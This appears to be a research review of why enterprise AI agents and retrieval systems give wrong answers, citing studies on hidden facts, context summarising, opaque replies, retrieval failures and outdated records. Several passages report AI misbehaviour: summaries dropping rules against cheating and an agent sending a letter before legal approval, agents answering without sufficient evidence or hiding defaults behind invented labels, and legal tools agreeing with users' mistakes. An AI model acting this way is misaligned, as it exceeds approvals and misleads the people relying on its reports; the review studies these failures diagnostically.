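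The gains probably overstate what a company would achieve by writing down what its staff know. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the experts' sentences often contain pieces of the correct query, which a finance manager writing a handbook for next month's questions wouldn't have. For a question about the rate of free school meals, the sentence gives the exact division and column names. In a test without such leaked answers, the score of CodeS-7B, a small model trained with the sentences, fell from 57.17% to 41.72%. The problem may also affect the MongoDB comparison, because the coding agent that rewrote the sentences had the correct query in its input.

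Yun and Lee observe that most of this "outside" knowledge, apart from mathematical formulas, could come from the database's structure, its description files and the values it holds. They built a program that searches these and writes explanatory sentences. It raised the GPT-4 score from 35.46% to as much as 53.19%, close to the result with the experts' sentences. For the GPT-4o system, it closed only about a third of the gap between the scores with and without the experts' sentences. Some apparent gaps in context therefore arise because the system fails to examine data it can already reach.

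Extra knowledge can also be wrong. Yun and Lee found mistakes in 105 of the 1,534 sentences in one part of the benchmark. Four small models scored 8 to 10 points higher on the affected questions after the researchers corrected the mistakes.

Even when given the relevant knowledge, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked wrong on almost 30% of the MongoDB questions. Nguyen and colleagues examined 100 of these answers and judged 37 to be acceptable alternatives to the benchmark's own. Another 33 contained a wrong calculation, and in 12 the model had misinterpreted the knowledge.

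### Facts hidden in a company's own systems

Questions asked at work seldom include a sentence from an expert giving the missing facts. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could work out such facts from the evidence in a company's systems. The researchers work at Eon, and *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes Era as a product that generates artificial companies.

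For the test, Era generated a large fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded sales calls. Agents could read these records through simulated versions of common business software, such as Salesforce for sales records, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for calls.

The researchers first used 27 questions they call computable, because the question or a company document states every rule the agent needs. One asks what percentage of customers in each size class have an urgent support ticket open. Agents that could run code answered most of these easily. The four strongest models scored between 22 and 25 out of 27, but they attempted each question only once, so the scores are too close to rank them.

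Eight further questions each depend on a fact that neither the question nor any document states, and the obvious record leads to a wrong answer. One is how much service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owes its customer Dovewood Analytics. The contract record in Salesforce shows 0%, but at the end of a recorded call the salesperson promises five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. The credit is capped at 15% and starts in the first such month.

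Zendesk has urgent tickets from Dovewood in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months at five percentage points each would make 20%, so the 15% limit applies. The credit runs for ten months, from December 2023 until the contract ends in September 2024. An agent had to give all three values correctly to pass.

The study paired six models with two agent programs, only one of which could run code. Each of the resulting 12 agents attempted each question three times, so every question had 36 runs.

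| What the agent had to find | Where the evidence was | Correct runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact had left a customer, and when | Remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped a planned purchase | Remark on a call | 13 |
| A salesperson's expected sales today, under the rules of an old report | Rows of the report | 12 |
| Which planned feature a lost deal was waiting for | Remark on a call | 10 |
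| What service credit the company owed | Remark on a call | 10 |
| Which of two conflicting deal amounts the forecast used | A property on one record | 7 |
| Which of several renewal offers a customer signed | Dates on the offers | 1 |
| Which engineer had the most open work on the current roadmap | The date an old project stopped changing | 0 |

Only two models did well, and success on the computable questions poorly predicted success on the questions with hidden facts. Claude Sonnet 5 matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the computable questions but answered far fewer of the ones with hidden facts.

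| Model | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Computable, with code (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running code raised GPT-6 Astra's computable score from 8 to 24 but made little difference on the hidden facts. A script can read thousands of records quickly, but it still needs a rule for choosing among them.

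The agents did worst on the renewal offer and the roadmap, where nothing names the right record. They answered these two questions correctly once in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract gives 84, but 12 agents with three runs on each of two questions make 72.) The four agents built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra searched least on these questions, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six questions. They also never declined to answer these two. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that the agents found a plausible value and stopped. This is likely, but the result files don't include the wrong answers, so nobody can check which values the agents chose.

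The scoring counts an abstention as a failure, which may not suit every company. Claude Fable 5.1 never abstained in its 48 runs and failed 15 of them. GPT-6 Astra had fewer correct runs, but 10 of its 23 failures were abstentions. A company that would much rather have no figure than a wrong one might rate the two models about equally.

Some of these failures are retrieval or model errors rather than context gaps as defined earlier. The salesperson's promise was in a connected system, so missing the call was a retrieval error, and finding it but miscounting the months would be a model error. The roadmap question is closer to a context gap because staff would know which project was current, although a careful agent could have worked it out from the dates.

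The results come from one generated company, and with 24 runs per agent, most differences between agents could be due to chance. The researchers did not test people. They describe the missing facts as the kind an employee learns in the first weeks, which is plausible, but a new employee with only these records might also struggle. The remarks are also artificial, because the program adds each one to the end of a call about something else.

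### What agents lose during long tasks

Agents can also lose facts they have already found. *Slipstream* (2026) describes summarising, or compaction, as a routine part of long runs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* gives an example from a web research task in which a summary erased four facts the agent had verified, so the agent had to guess.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's performance falls when a summary replaces its work history. They chose 200 tasks that the agent had completed in all three of its attempts, and stopped one successful run of each task partway through. Twelve models each summarized the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued with the original instructions and one of the summaries. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude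 Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. Averaged over the twelve models, agents completed about 74% of coding tasks, 43% of web research tasks and 32% of office tasks, though the office figure comes from only 25 tasks. Much of the progress in coding is in the changed files, which remain after a summary, but most of the progress in web research is in the history. Success on research tasks therefore fell from 52.9% when the summary came early to 34.6% when it came late, while success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%.

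Summaries caused problems when they omitted or distorted facts. When a summary left out a fact, agents often repeated work and ran out of steps. A distorted summary could present a tentative idea as settled, so the agent stopped too early. For example, if an agent had noted that the director might mean the calendar quarter, a summary could say that she meant it, and the agent would have no reason to check.

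The test was strict, because after the summary an agent could take no more steps than the original run had taken from that point. A company that allowed extra steps would probably see fewer tasks fail. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summarising had a much smaller effect on task scores. For two models with context windows of a million tokens (pieces of text), starting to summarise earlier or later made no measurable difference.

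The same study found that summaries also dropped rules, a loss the scores did not reflect. On one benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating on average, and later summaries dropped more. Agents could recover lost progress from files on disk, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. In an office, a summary could drop an instruction such as "don't email the customer before legal has approved the letter", and the agent might then write the letter well but send it before legal has approved it.

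*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect errors in the summary without the original text. Developers can protect essential rules by exempting them from summarising. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, cite an experiment by Shiyang Chen in which pinning the rules in place reduced later violations.

### When only the agent has the context

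Jiang and colleagues' own experiments examine the reverse problem, in which the agent's reply relies on material that the person who asked has never seen. In one example, an agent reported that a result matched the "stated failure mode" of "R07" without explaining that R07 was the number a search tool had given to a research paper.

The researchers gave each of eight models two research projects and two business projects, such as a price change for a subscription product. A scripted requester sent 15 messages in each project, which produced 480 replies in total. Another language model, taking the requester's position, listed the questions a reader would need answered to understand each reply. It then looked for the answers in the reply and in what the requester had already seen. A reply failed if any question had no answer, if it was in the wrong language, or if it did not answer the request.

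By this standard, 258 replies (54%) failed. They contained 475 information gaps, meaning expressions the requester could not interpret. The categories in the table overlap because a reply could fail in several ways.

| Problem | Share of the 258 failed replies |
|---|---|
| Pointer to material the requester had not seen | 46.1% |
| Label that the agent had invented during the work | 42.2% |
| Request not answered | 28.3% |
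| Unexplained technical term | 23.6% |
| Wrong language | 6.6% |
| Missing background | 1.6% |

Failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Replies after three or more rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time, so people were least likely to understand the replies that reported the most work. More than half of the invented labels first appeared in the agent's own files, saved notes or tool requests.

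The automated reader is reasonably accurate but misses some problems. Its verdict matched the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 sampled replies, with a kappa of 0.60 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The annotators marked as failing 26% of the replies in which it found no gap.

These gaps make it harder for a user to notice a wrong default. Suppose the assistant tells the director that it counted lost customers "using def_v2", the label in its own notes for a count that includes trials. She can't tell from the label that trials were included, so she can't tell that the definition is wrong.

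Giving the models detailed writing requirements helped more than telling them what the reader had seen. The researchers had the models write their replies again under different instructions at 256 points in the projects. A note that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies changed the failure rate from 52% to 50%, which could be chance. Detailed requirements, including a direct answer at the start and a definition of every unfamiliar name, reduced it to 43%. When a second model rewrote the original replies under the same requirements, the rate was 36%, and the rewritten replies also had fewer factual errors and omissions. A company can add detailed requirements or a second model without connecting any new data, but more than a third of replies still failed in both cases.

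### Is context the main bottleneck?

Bakal argues that the main obstacle for agents in software development is how companies organise their knowledge, not the models' ability. Many companies that sell data products make similar claims and have a commercial interest in them. Gruenbaum and colleagues, whose employer's product generated their test company, describe the missing knowledge as "a handful of facts" and recommend a written store of them. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to examine the comparison behind the claim.

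Bakal's evidence is a survey of 67 Yahoo engineers who used a collection of written instructions for agents. They reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This suggests the instructions were useful, but a survey can't show whether a better model would have saved more time. Company surveys in which respondents name missing context as a barrier have the same limitation.

More context can also make results worse. Bakal cites one study in which instruction files in software projects reduced agents' running time by 28%, and another in which such files lowered the task completion rate and raised costs by over 20%. He concludes that companies need to structure their knowledge better. Some of the files may also have told agents things they didn't need.

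To support the claim, an experiment has to vary the knowledge while keeping the model, questions, tools, number of steps and scoring the same. It then has to vary the model while keeping the knowledge the same, to compare the two effects. The people who write the knowledge down should not see the test questions or the correct answers, because otherwise the experiment would partly measure how well a model copies.

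Apart from the problem of leaked answers, Nguyen and colleagues' database results come closest to showing whether missing knowledge or the model itself is the main bottleneck. Supplying the knowledge raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 17 points, while switching to Claude Opus 4.5 without the knowledge raised it by about 10. For a company choosing between those two models, the knowledge mattered more. But replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude Opus 4.5 added 32 points, compared with 12 from giving Llama the knowledge. The main bottleneck therefore depends on the model a company starts with and the alternatives it has.

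The Era results don't show how much failure comes from missing context, because every agent had access to the same records. Scores ranged from 0 to 18 out of 24, so models differ greatly in how well they recover unstated facts, and a better model can sometimes make up for poor documentation. Gruenbaum and colleagues propose running the same agents with and without a written store of the missing facts to measure how much of the remaining failure comes from the lack of context.

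## When does document search cause the error?

Suppose the finance team writes the trial rule into the reporting handbook and connects the handbook to the assistant, but the director still gets 460 as the answer. Better search would help if the search missed the rule, but not if the model received it and failed to apply it.

### How a passage reaches the model

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides retrieval-augmented generation into indexing, which usually happens before anyone asks a question, and querying, which happens each time someone asks one.

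Indexing software first cuts each document into short pieces called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, or embedding, that roughly represents what the text is about, and the system stores both in a database. Barnett and colleagues note that very small chunks make some questions unanswerable, while very long ones bring irrelevant text into the answer. A badly placed cut can also separate a rule from the items it covers. If the heading "Do not count as customers" ends up in one chunk and the list beneath it in another, the chunk that mentions trials no longer includes the instruction to exclude them.

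When the director asks her question, a language model may first rewrite it, using the earlier conversation to work out what a word such as "they" refers to. The system then turns the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. To find q · d, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the embeddings, treated as arrows in space. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A chunk with the embedding (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.6, so it ranks lower.

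The system keeps the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps five, and may re-rank them with a slower, more careful method. It then puts them into the model's input, dropping or shortening some if there are too many. The model reads these passages and writes an answer.

A chunk with a high similarity score is about the same subject as the question, but it may not be useful. An old version of the trial rule probably uses nearly the same words as the current one, so the two will have nearly the same score. To rank the current rule higher, the system needs other information, such as a date or a label marking the old version as superseded.

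### The seven failure points

Barnett and colleagues based their list of seven failure points on three systems they had built. One helps doctoral students review research papers, another answers students' questions from course material, and the third answers biomedical questions. They tested the third on 1,000 questions from a public dataset. The table shows where each failure point occurs on the path from document to answer. Their scheme does not include the direct causes in the last column.

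| Failure point | What happens | Step | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | No connected document contains the answer | Before indexing | Context gap, if staff knew the fact |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The right chunk ranks too low for the system to keep it | Ranking | Retrieval error |
| Not in context | The search finds the right chunk, but it doesn't reach the model | Assembling | Retrieval error |
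| Not extracted | The model receives the answer but fails to pick it out | Answering | Model error |
| Wrong format | The model ignores a request for a table or list | Answering | Model error |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed | Answering | Specification gap or model error |
| Incomplete | The model leaves out some of the information it received | Answering | Model error |

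Only two of the seven problems are retrieval errors, so a company that responds to every bad answer by improving its search may leave most of the seven unfixed.

Some of the labels depend on the circumstances. If nobody in the company knows the missing fact, inventing an answer is a model error. According to Barnett and colleagues, models often fail to extract the answer because the passages contain too much irrelevant text or contradict each other. Contradictory records are a data error. Incorrect specificity can result from a question that is too general, which is a specification gap. Splitting documents badly is not a separate failure point, but it can lead to a missed chunk or an incomplete answer.

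An engineer can use the list to decide where to look, but the researchers don't report how often each failure occurred. For the biomedical system, they read every answer an automated evaluator had marked inaccurate, along with 40 other cases. They found the evaluator's ratings harsher than a human reader's, but acknowledge that they are not medical experts and that the model's answers may have reflected knowledge they lacked.

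### Did the passages contain the answer?

To tell a search failure from a model failure, an investigator has to know whether the model received enough material to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a label for this. A question with a set of passages has sufficient context if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born.

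The retrieved passages must contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the information sufficient, because it places Paris in France.

A company can apply this label without knowing the correct answer, so it can use the label on live questions. But passages with a false answer also count as sufficient, and the label doesn't detect specification gaps. By the researchers' reasoning, passages with clearly marked counts for both kinds of quarter would be sufficient for the director's question, even though they don't show which kind she means.

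The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and used them to test automatic methods. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93.0% of the time. A simpler check, which looked for the correct answer's wording in the passages, agreed 80.9% of the time. It is less accurate partly because a name can appear in a passage that doesn't answer the question.

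The table shows how four models did on the same 115 questions, which the researchers split by the human label. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
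| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

The three strongest models of that time answered well when the material was sufficient. When it was not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered more than a third of the questions wrongly. The groups contain only 63 and 52 questions, so one answer changes a percentage by almost two points. All four models declined more often than they answered wrongly here, but Joren and colleagues found the opposite tendency on larger benchmarks, especially for questions that require combining several facts.

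Searching for documents can make a model less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved passages and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of the drop is an improvement, because the passages answered some of the questions. The researchers suggest that simply having material may also make a model more confident.

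Models can answer correctly even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. On the larger benchmarks, the strongest models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A company that blocked every answer based on insufficient passages would therefore lose many correct ones.

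Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% among the questions it did answer. Training a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful. On one benchmark, the model declined 11.8% of questions before this training and about 2% or fewer afterwards.

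### Better search or a better model?

The label allows a company to divide its error rate into two parts:

P(error) = P(insufficient) × P(error | insufficient) + P(sufficient) × P(error | sufficient)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the invented company's assistant receives insufficient passages for 20% of questions. It answers 60% of those questions wrongly, along with 10% of the questions with sufficient passages. Its error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08, or 20%. If a weaker model answered 25% of the questions with sufficient passages wrongly, the rate would be 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.12 + 0.20, or 32%.

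The company could improve the search, replace the model with one that reads more accurately, or make the system decline to answer more often. The table shows the error rate after each change.

| Change | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 32% |
| Search delivers insufficient passages half as often | 15% | 28.5% |
| Model makes half as many errors with sufficient passages | 16% | 22% |
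| Model gives half as many wrong answers with insufficient passages | 14% | 26% |

Better search helps the stronger model slightly more than better reading does, while better reading helps the weaker model much more than better search does. Let p be the share of questions with insufficient passages, eᵢ the error rate on those questions, and eₛ the error rate on the rest. Halving p through better search lowers the total error rate by p(eᵢ − eₛ)/2, while halving eₛ through better reading lowers it by (1 − p)eₛ/2. Better search therefore helps more when p × eᵢ is greater than eₛ. Here p × eᵢ is 0.12 for both models, while eₛ is 0.10 for the stronger model and 0.25 for the weaker one.

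Declining more often reduces the stronger model's error rate the most, to 14%. That rate includes only wrong answers, so when the assistant declined, the director would still have to find the figure elsewhere.

Very small models are an extreme case, because their main problem is reading the passages they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even with a passage that contained the answer, the models failed on 85 to 100% of the questions they couldn't answer alone. The largest model answered 14.6% of these questions correctly with that passage and 8.0% with passages from an ordinary search. Adding passages also made the models get wrong at least 42% of the questions they had answered correctly without them.

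The test makes the models look worse than they are in two ways. It counted only exact matches with the expected answer, and a looser standard would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also chose passages that contained the answer's wording, but Joren and colleagues showed that such passages don't always contain enough information to answer the question. The main finding probably holds despite both problems. A firm that runs a very small model on its own computers, perhaps for privacy, should test whether the model can use a correct passage before paying for better search.

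### Twenty models and 495 annual reports

A larger study, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), provides real figures for the formula. Spörer asked six questions about each of 495 company annual reports, such as what the company's total revenue or legal form was. After checks, 2,967 questions remained, and twenty models from ten providers answered them all.

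The search was deliberately simple and gave every model the same passages. Software split each report into 1,000-token chunks that overlapped by 200 tokens, so that a cut was less likely to separate related text. It then retrieved the five chunks most similar to the question. Some reports had more than 700 pages, so five chunks were a very small part of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the answers by comparing them with reference answers prepared by people, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded those of four models. The grading model also labelled a question as a retrieval failure if the passages did not contain everything in the reference answer. This label requires knowing the correct answer, unlike the one Joren and colleagues developed. Other models regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the original grades on 89 to 94% of them.

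The study attributes 48.9% of the models' 20,682 failures to retrieval, 44.7% to comprehension and 9.1% to hallucination, meaning information that the source did not support. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some failures involved both comprehension errors and hallucinations. For example, an answer could misread one figure and invent another.

The formula reproduces these results. The passages were insufficient for 575 questions, or 19.4%, and the models answered 88.0% of those wrongly, compared with 22.1% of the other questions. The total error rate is therefore 0.194 × 0.880 + 0.806 × 0.221 = 0.171 + 0.178, or 34.9%. Questions with insufficient passages account for 17.1 percentage points of this, or about 49% of all failures.

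The study therefore seems to count every failure on those questions as a retrieval failure, although the models would have got some of them wrong anyway. If perfect search had made those 575 questions as easy as the others, the error rate would have fallen from 34.9% to 22.1%, preventing about 37% of the failures rather than 49%. The true figure could be even lower, because material that is hard to find, such as a table spread over several pages, may also be hard to read.

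The split between retrieval and comprehension also depends on which models a researcher includes. An earlier edition of the study tested eleven models, and Spörer explains that comprehension's share rose because the larger group included more weak ones. Every model received the same insufficient passages, but the weaker ones made more mistakes with the sufficient passages. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 11.6% when the passages were sufficient and about 87.5% when they were not, so retrieval accounts for about 64% of its failures. GPT-4o used the same search but had an error rate of 30.8% with sufficient passages. If its error rate with insufficient passages matched the average model's, retrieval accounts for only about 41% of its failures.

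Spörer concludes that there is more to gain from better search than from a better model. This is true for Claude Opus 4.6, for which p × eᵢ (17.0%) is larger than eₛ (11.6%). For the average of the twenty models, p × eᵢ is 17.1% and eₛ is 22.1%, so halving reading errors would help more than halving search failures. Spörer also suggests that a mid-ranked model with strong search could outperform the best model with the study's own search. By the same formula, the average model would match Claude Opus 4.6 only if its search failed on about 6% of questions instead of 19%.

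Some of the reading errors may also be due to faults in the questions. When asked for Unilever's business segments in 2021, only two of the twenty models gave the expected answer, a list of five areas for strategic growth such as skin care and plant-based foods. The passages also contained the company's three formal reporting segments, and Spörer attributes the errors to confusion between the two lists. But a financial analyst might well expect the formal segments, so the question was at least ambiguous. By contrast, all twenty models correctly gave Toyota's legal form, which its report states plainly.

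The 49% is unlikely to apply directly to a company's own assistant. The reference answers came from the reports, so every test question had an answer in the store. An office assistant will receive some questions that its documents don't answer, and better search can't help with those. The search was also basic, although Spörer tried delivering ten chunks and re-ranking them, and saw no meaningful gain for the extra computation.

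### Do newer models decline when they should?

Spörer's more recent study did not count abstentions, but it did measure how often models answered correctly when the passages were insufficient. The average was 12.0%. Grok 4 had the lowest rate, at 6.6%, while four models, including Kimi K2.6, scored between 20% and 29%. Some of these correct answers were possible because the passages contained part of the information. For example, on questions about key financial figures, the judge accepted answers with at least 60% of the expected figures if they included the most important ones.

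Some models rarely invented information, even when the passages were insufficient. Across all questions, the hallucination rate was 0.13% for Kimi K2.6 and 0.17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models still failed most of the questions with insufficient passages, so they must have declined to answer, answered incompletely or misused a real figure. By contrast, Mistral 3 had a hallucination rate of 13.0% even when the passages were sufficient.

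Gruenbaum and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer in their test with the fictional company. Claude Fable 5.1 never declined, even when it failed, while GPT-6 Astra sometimes did. At least some 2026 models therefore still tend to answer without enough material, but this tendency varies too much for a company to assume that its own model has it or lacks it. A company can check by removing the answers to some questions from the document store and then asking its model those questions.

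A system can also search again before it declines to answer. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that lists the facts a question requires, checks which of them the retrieved passages contain, and writes new searches for the rest. It does this for up to three rounds. Going from one round to three raised its score from 0.398 to 0.447 on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions often require facts from several documents. The score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the expected answer, and 1 is perfect.

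Repeated searches can find a document that the first search missed, but not a rule that nobody has written down. The search stops too early if the model's check wrongly classifies the retrieved information as sufficient.

### A test of legal research tools

Lawyers use commercial products that search large collections of cases and statutes and write answers with citations. Vendors have made strong claims about the accuracy of these products. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that document search reduced hallucinations in one of the company's products "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

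The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the questions that made the products look worst. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time (such as whether a court had overturned a case), 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption about the law. They entered the questions by hand between March and May 2024.

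People with legal expertise then graded every answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if it refused to answer the question, did not address it or lacked citations for its main claims. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them on 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77.

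Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it was accurate on only 19% and incomplete on 62%. It could search only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Many of its incomplete answers were therefore probably due to missing content rather than a failed search. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without document search.

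The researchers looked for causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the product listed as its sources. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search did not find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
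| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each product's hallucinated answers, so multiplying them by the hallucination rates gives a fairer comparison. Poor search contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% and 20%, respectively. Most of the difference between the two products therefore came from how they used the documents rather than how well they found them. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more statements that could be false.

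Lexis+ AI made a clear retrieval error when the researchers asked it about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. Its answer relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a legal term that sounds similar but has a different meaning. Finding the right source can itself require legal reasoning. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the main issue was negligence.

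The cause is harder to identify when an AI cites a source that does not apply, such as a case from the wrong court or one that a later decision has overruled. The search may have returned only the wrong source, or the model may have ignored a warning in the text. The researchers often couldn't tell which had happened, because the products list the documents they found but not the exact passages the model received. The model seems to have been at fault in one example, where Ask Practical Law AI presented an abortion standard as current law but cited three articles that discuss its reversal, one of which mentions the "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

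The study shows that document search had not eliminated false answers from these products, but its percentages don't estimate how often such answers occur in everyday legal work. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, and only the companies know what lawyers usually ask. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a LexisNexis executive said that the company's data suggested a much lower rate. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and its figure may rest on a narrower definition of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which the researchers say is true only in that the links lead to real documents.

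The results also describe products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. LLRX adds that the study did not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released that August. A law firm assessing a current product would need new test questions, because the companies could have corrected the published errors without fixing the underlying problem.

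## What if the stored records are wrong, old or contradictory?

A search can return the right record even when that record is false. In the invented company, the 20 unlinked renewals led to the answer of 420, and a better search would have returned the same records.

### Four kinds of data error

A false entry is wrong from the day somebody makes it. The missing links are one example, and a clerk who types the wrong closing month creates another. Such records don't look unusual.

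Outdated documents still turn up in searches. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions score almost the same in a search. Software manuals have the same problem. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks how stable a function is in one version of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code. The search returns pages for three versions that give different answers.

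Two sources can also disagree while both are in force. *Policy Central* (2026) looks for conflicting provisions in one police department's policy library. Its test set has 302 pairs of provisions, 26 of them conflicting, from about 84 documents. The researchers deliberately included more conflicts than a random sample would contain, so the set doesn't show how common conflicts are. Subject experts have not yet labeled the pairs.

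Finally, departments can use the same field or category differently. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a US health insurer's data agent that had to calculate how often members of Medicare Advantage, a private form of the public Medicare insurance, returned to hospital within 30 days. The claims database divided Medicare into several levels of plan, while the enrolment database had only two, with different names. The agent merged the categories under the shared word "Medicare" and wrongly included people on the original public plan.

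Not all such cases are data errors under the earlier definitions. If the model receives an old rule and a new one, both clearly dated, and applies the old one, that is a model error. The Medicare case is also debatable. Both databases kept the two groups apart, so a more careful agent might have filtered them correctly. Thoughtworks blames missing knowledge of how the two systems relate, which would make the case a context gap.

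### Why a faithful answer can be wrong

Many companies check whether an answer is faithful, meaning that the material given to the model supports it. A faithful answer is correct only if that material is true, still applies, and means what the reader thinks it means. The table gives an invented example of each kind of data error.

| Data error | Example | Why the answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The database does not link 20 renewals | The count of 420 matches the records |
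| Superseded document | An old page gives customers 30 days to cancel, but the rule is now 60 | The page contains "30 days" |
| Disagreement | A contract gives a 10% discount and the billing system 15% | One source supports "10%" |
| Differing fields | "End date" means the day of notice in sales and the last payment in finance | The query returns the dates in the field it names |

A check could catch disagreement between sources by comparing them with each other as well as with the answer. *ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a measure of how language models handle conflicting evidence. The measure can't help when the model receives only one document and that document is false.

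### Adding one old passage to a correct one

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured what happens when a model receives an outdated passage along with a correct one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then wrote questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. They tested models on 10,000 questions, giving them the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

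The table compares two conditions. In one, the model received a correct passage and two irrelevant ones. In the other, the researchers added a single outdated passage. Answers that were neither correct nor wrong expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
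| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

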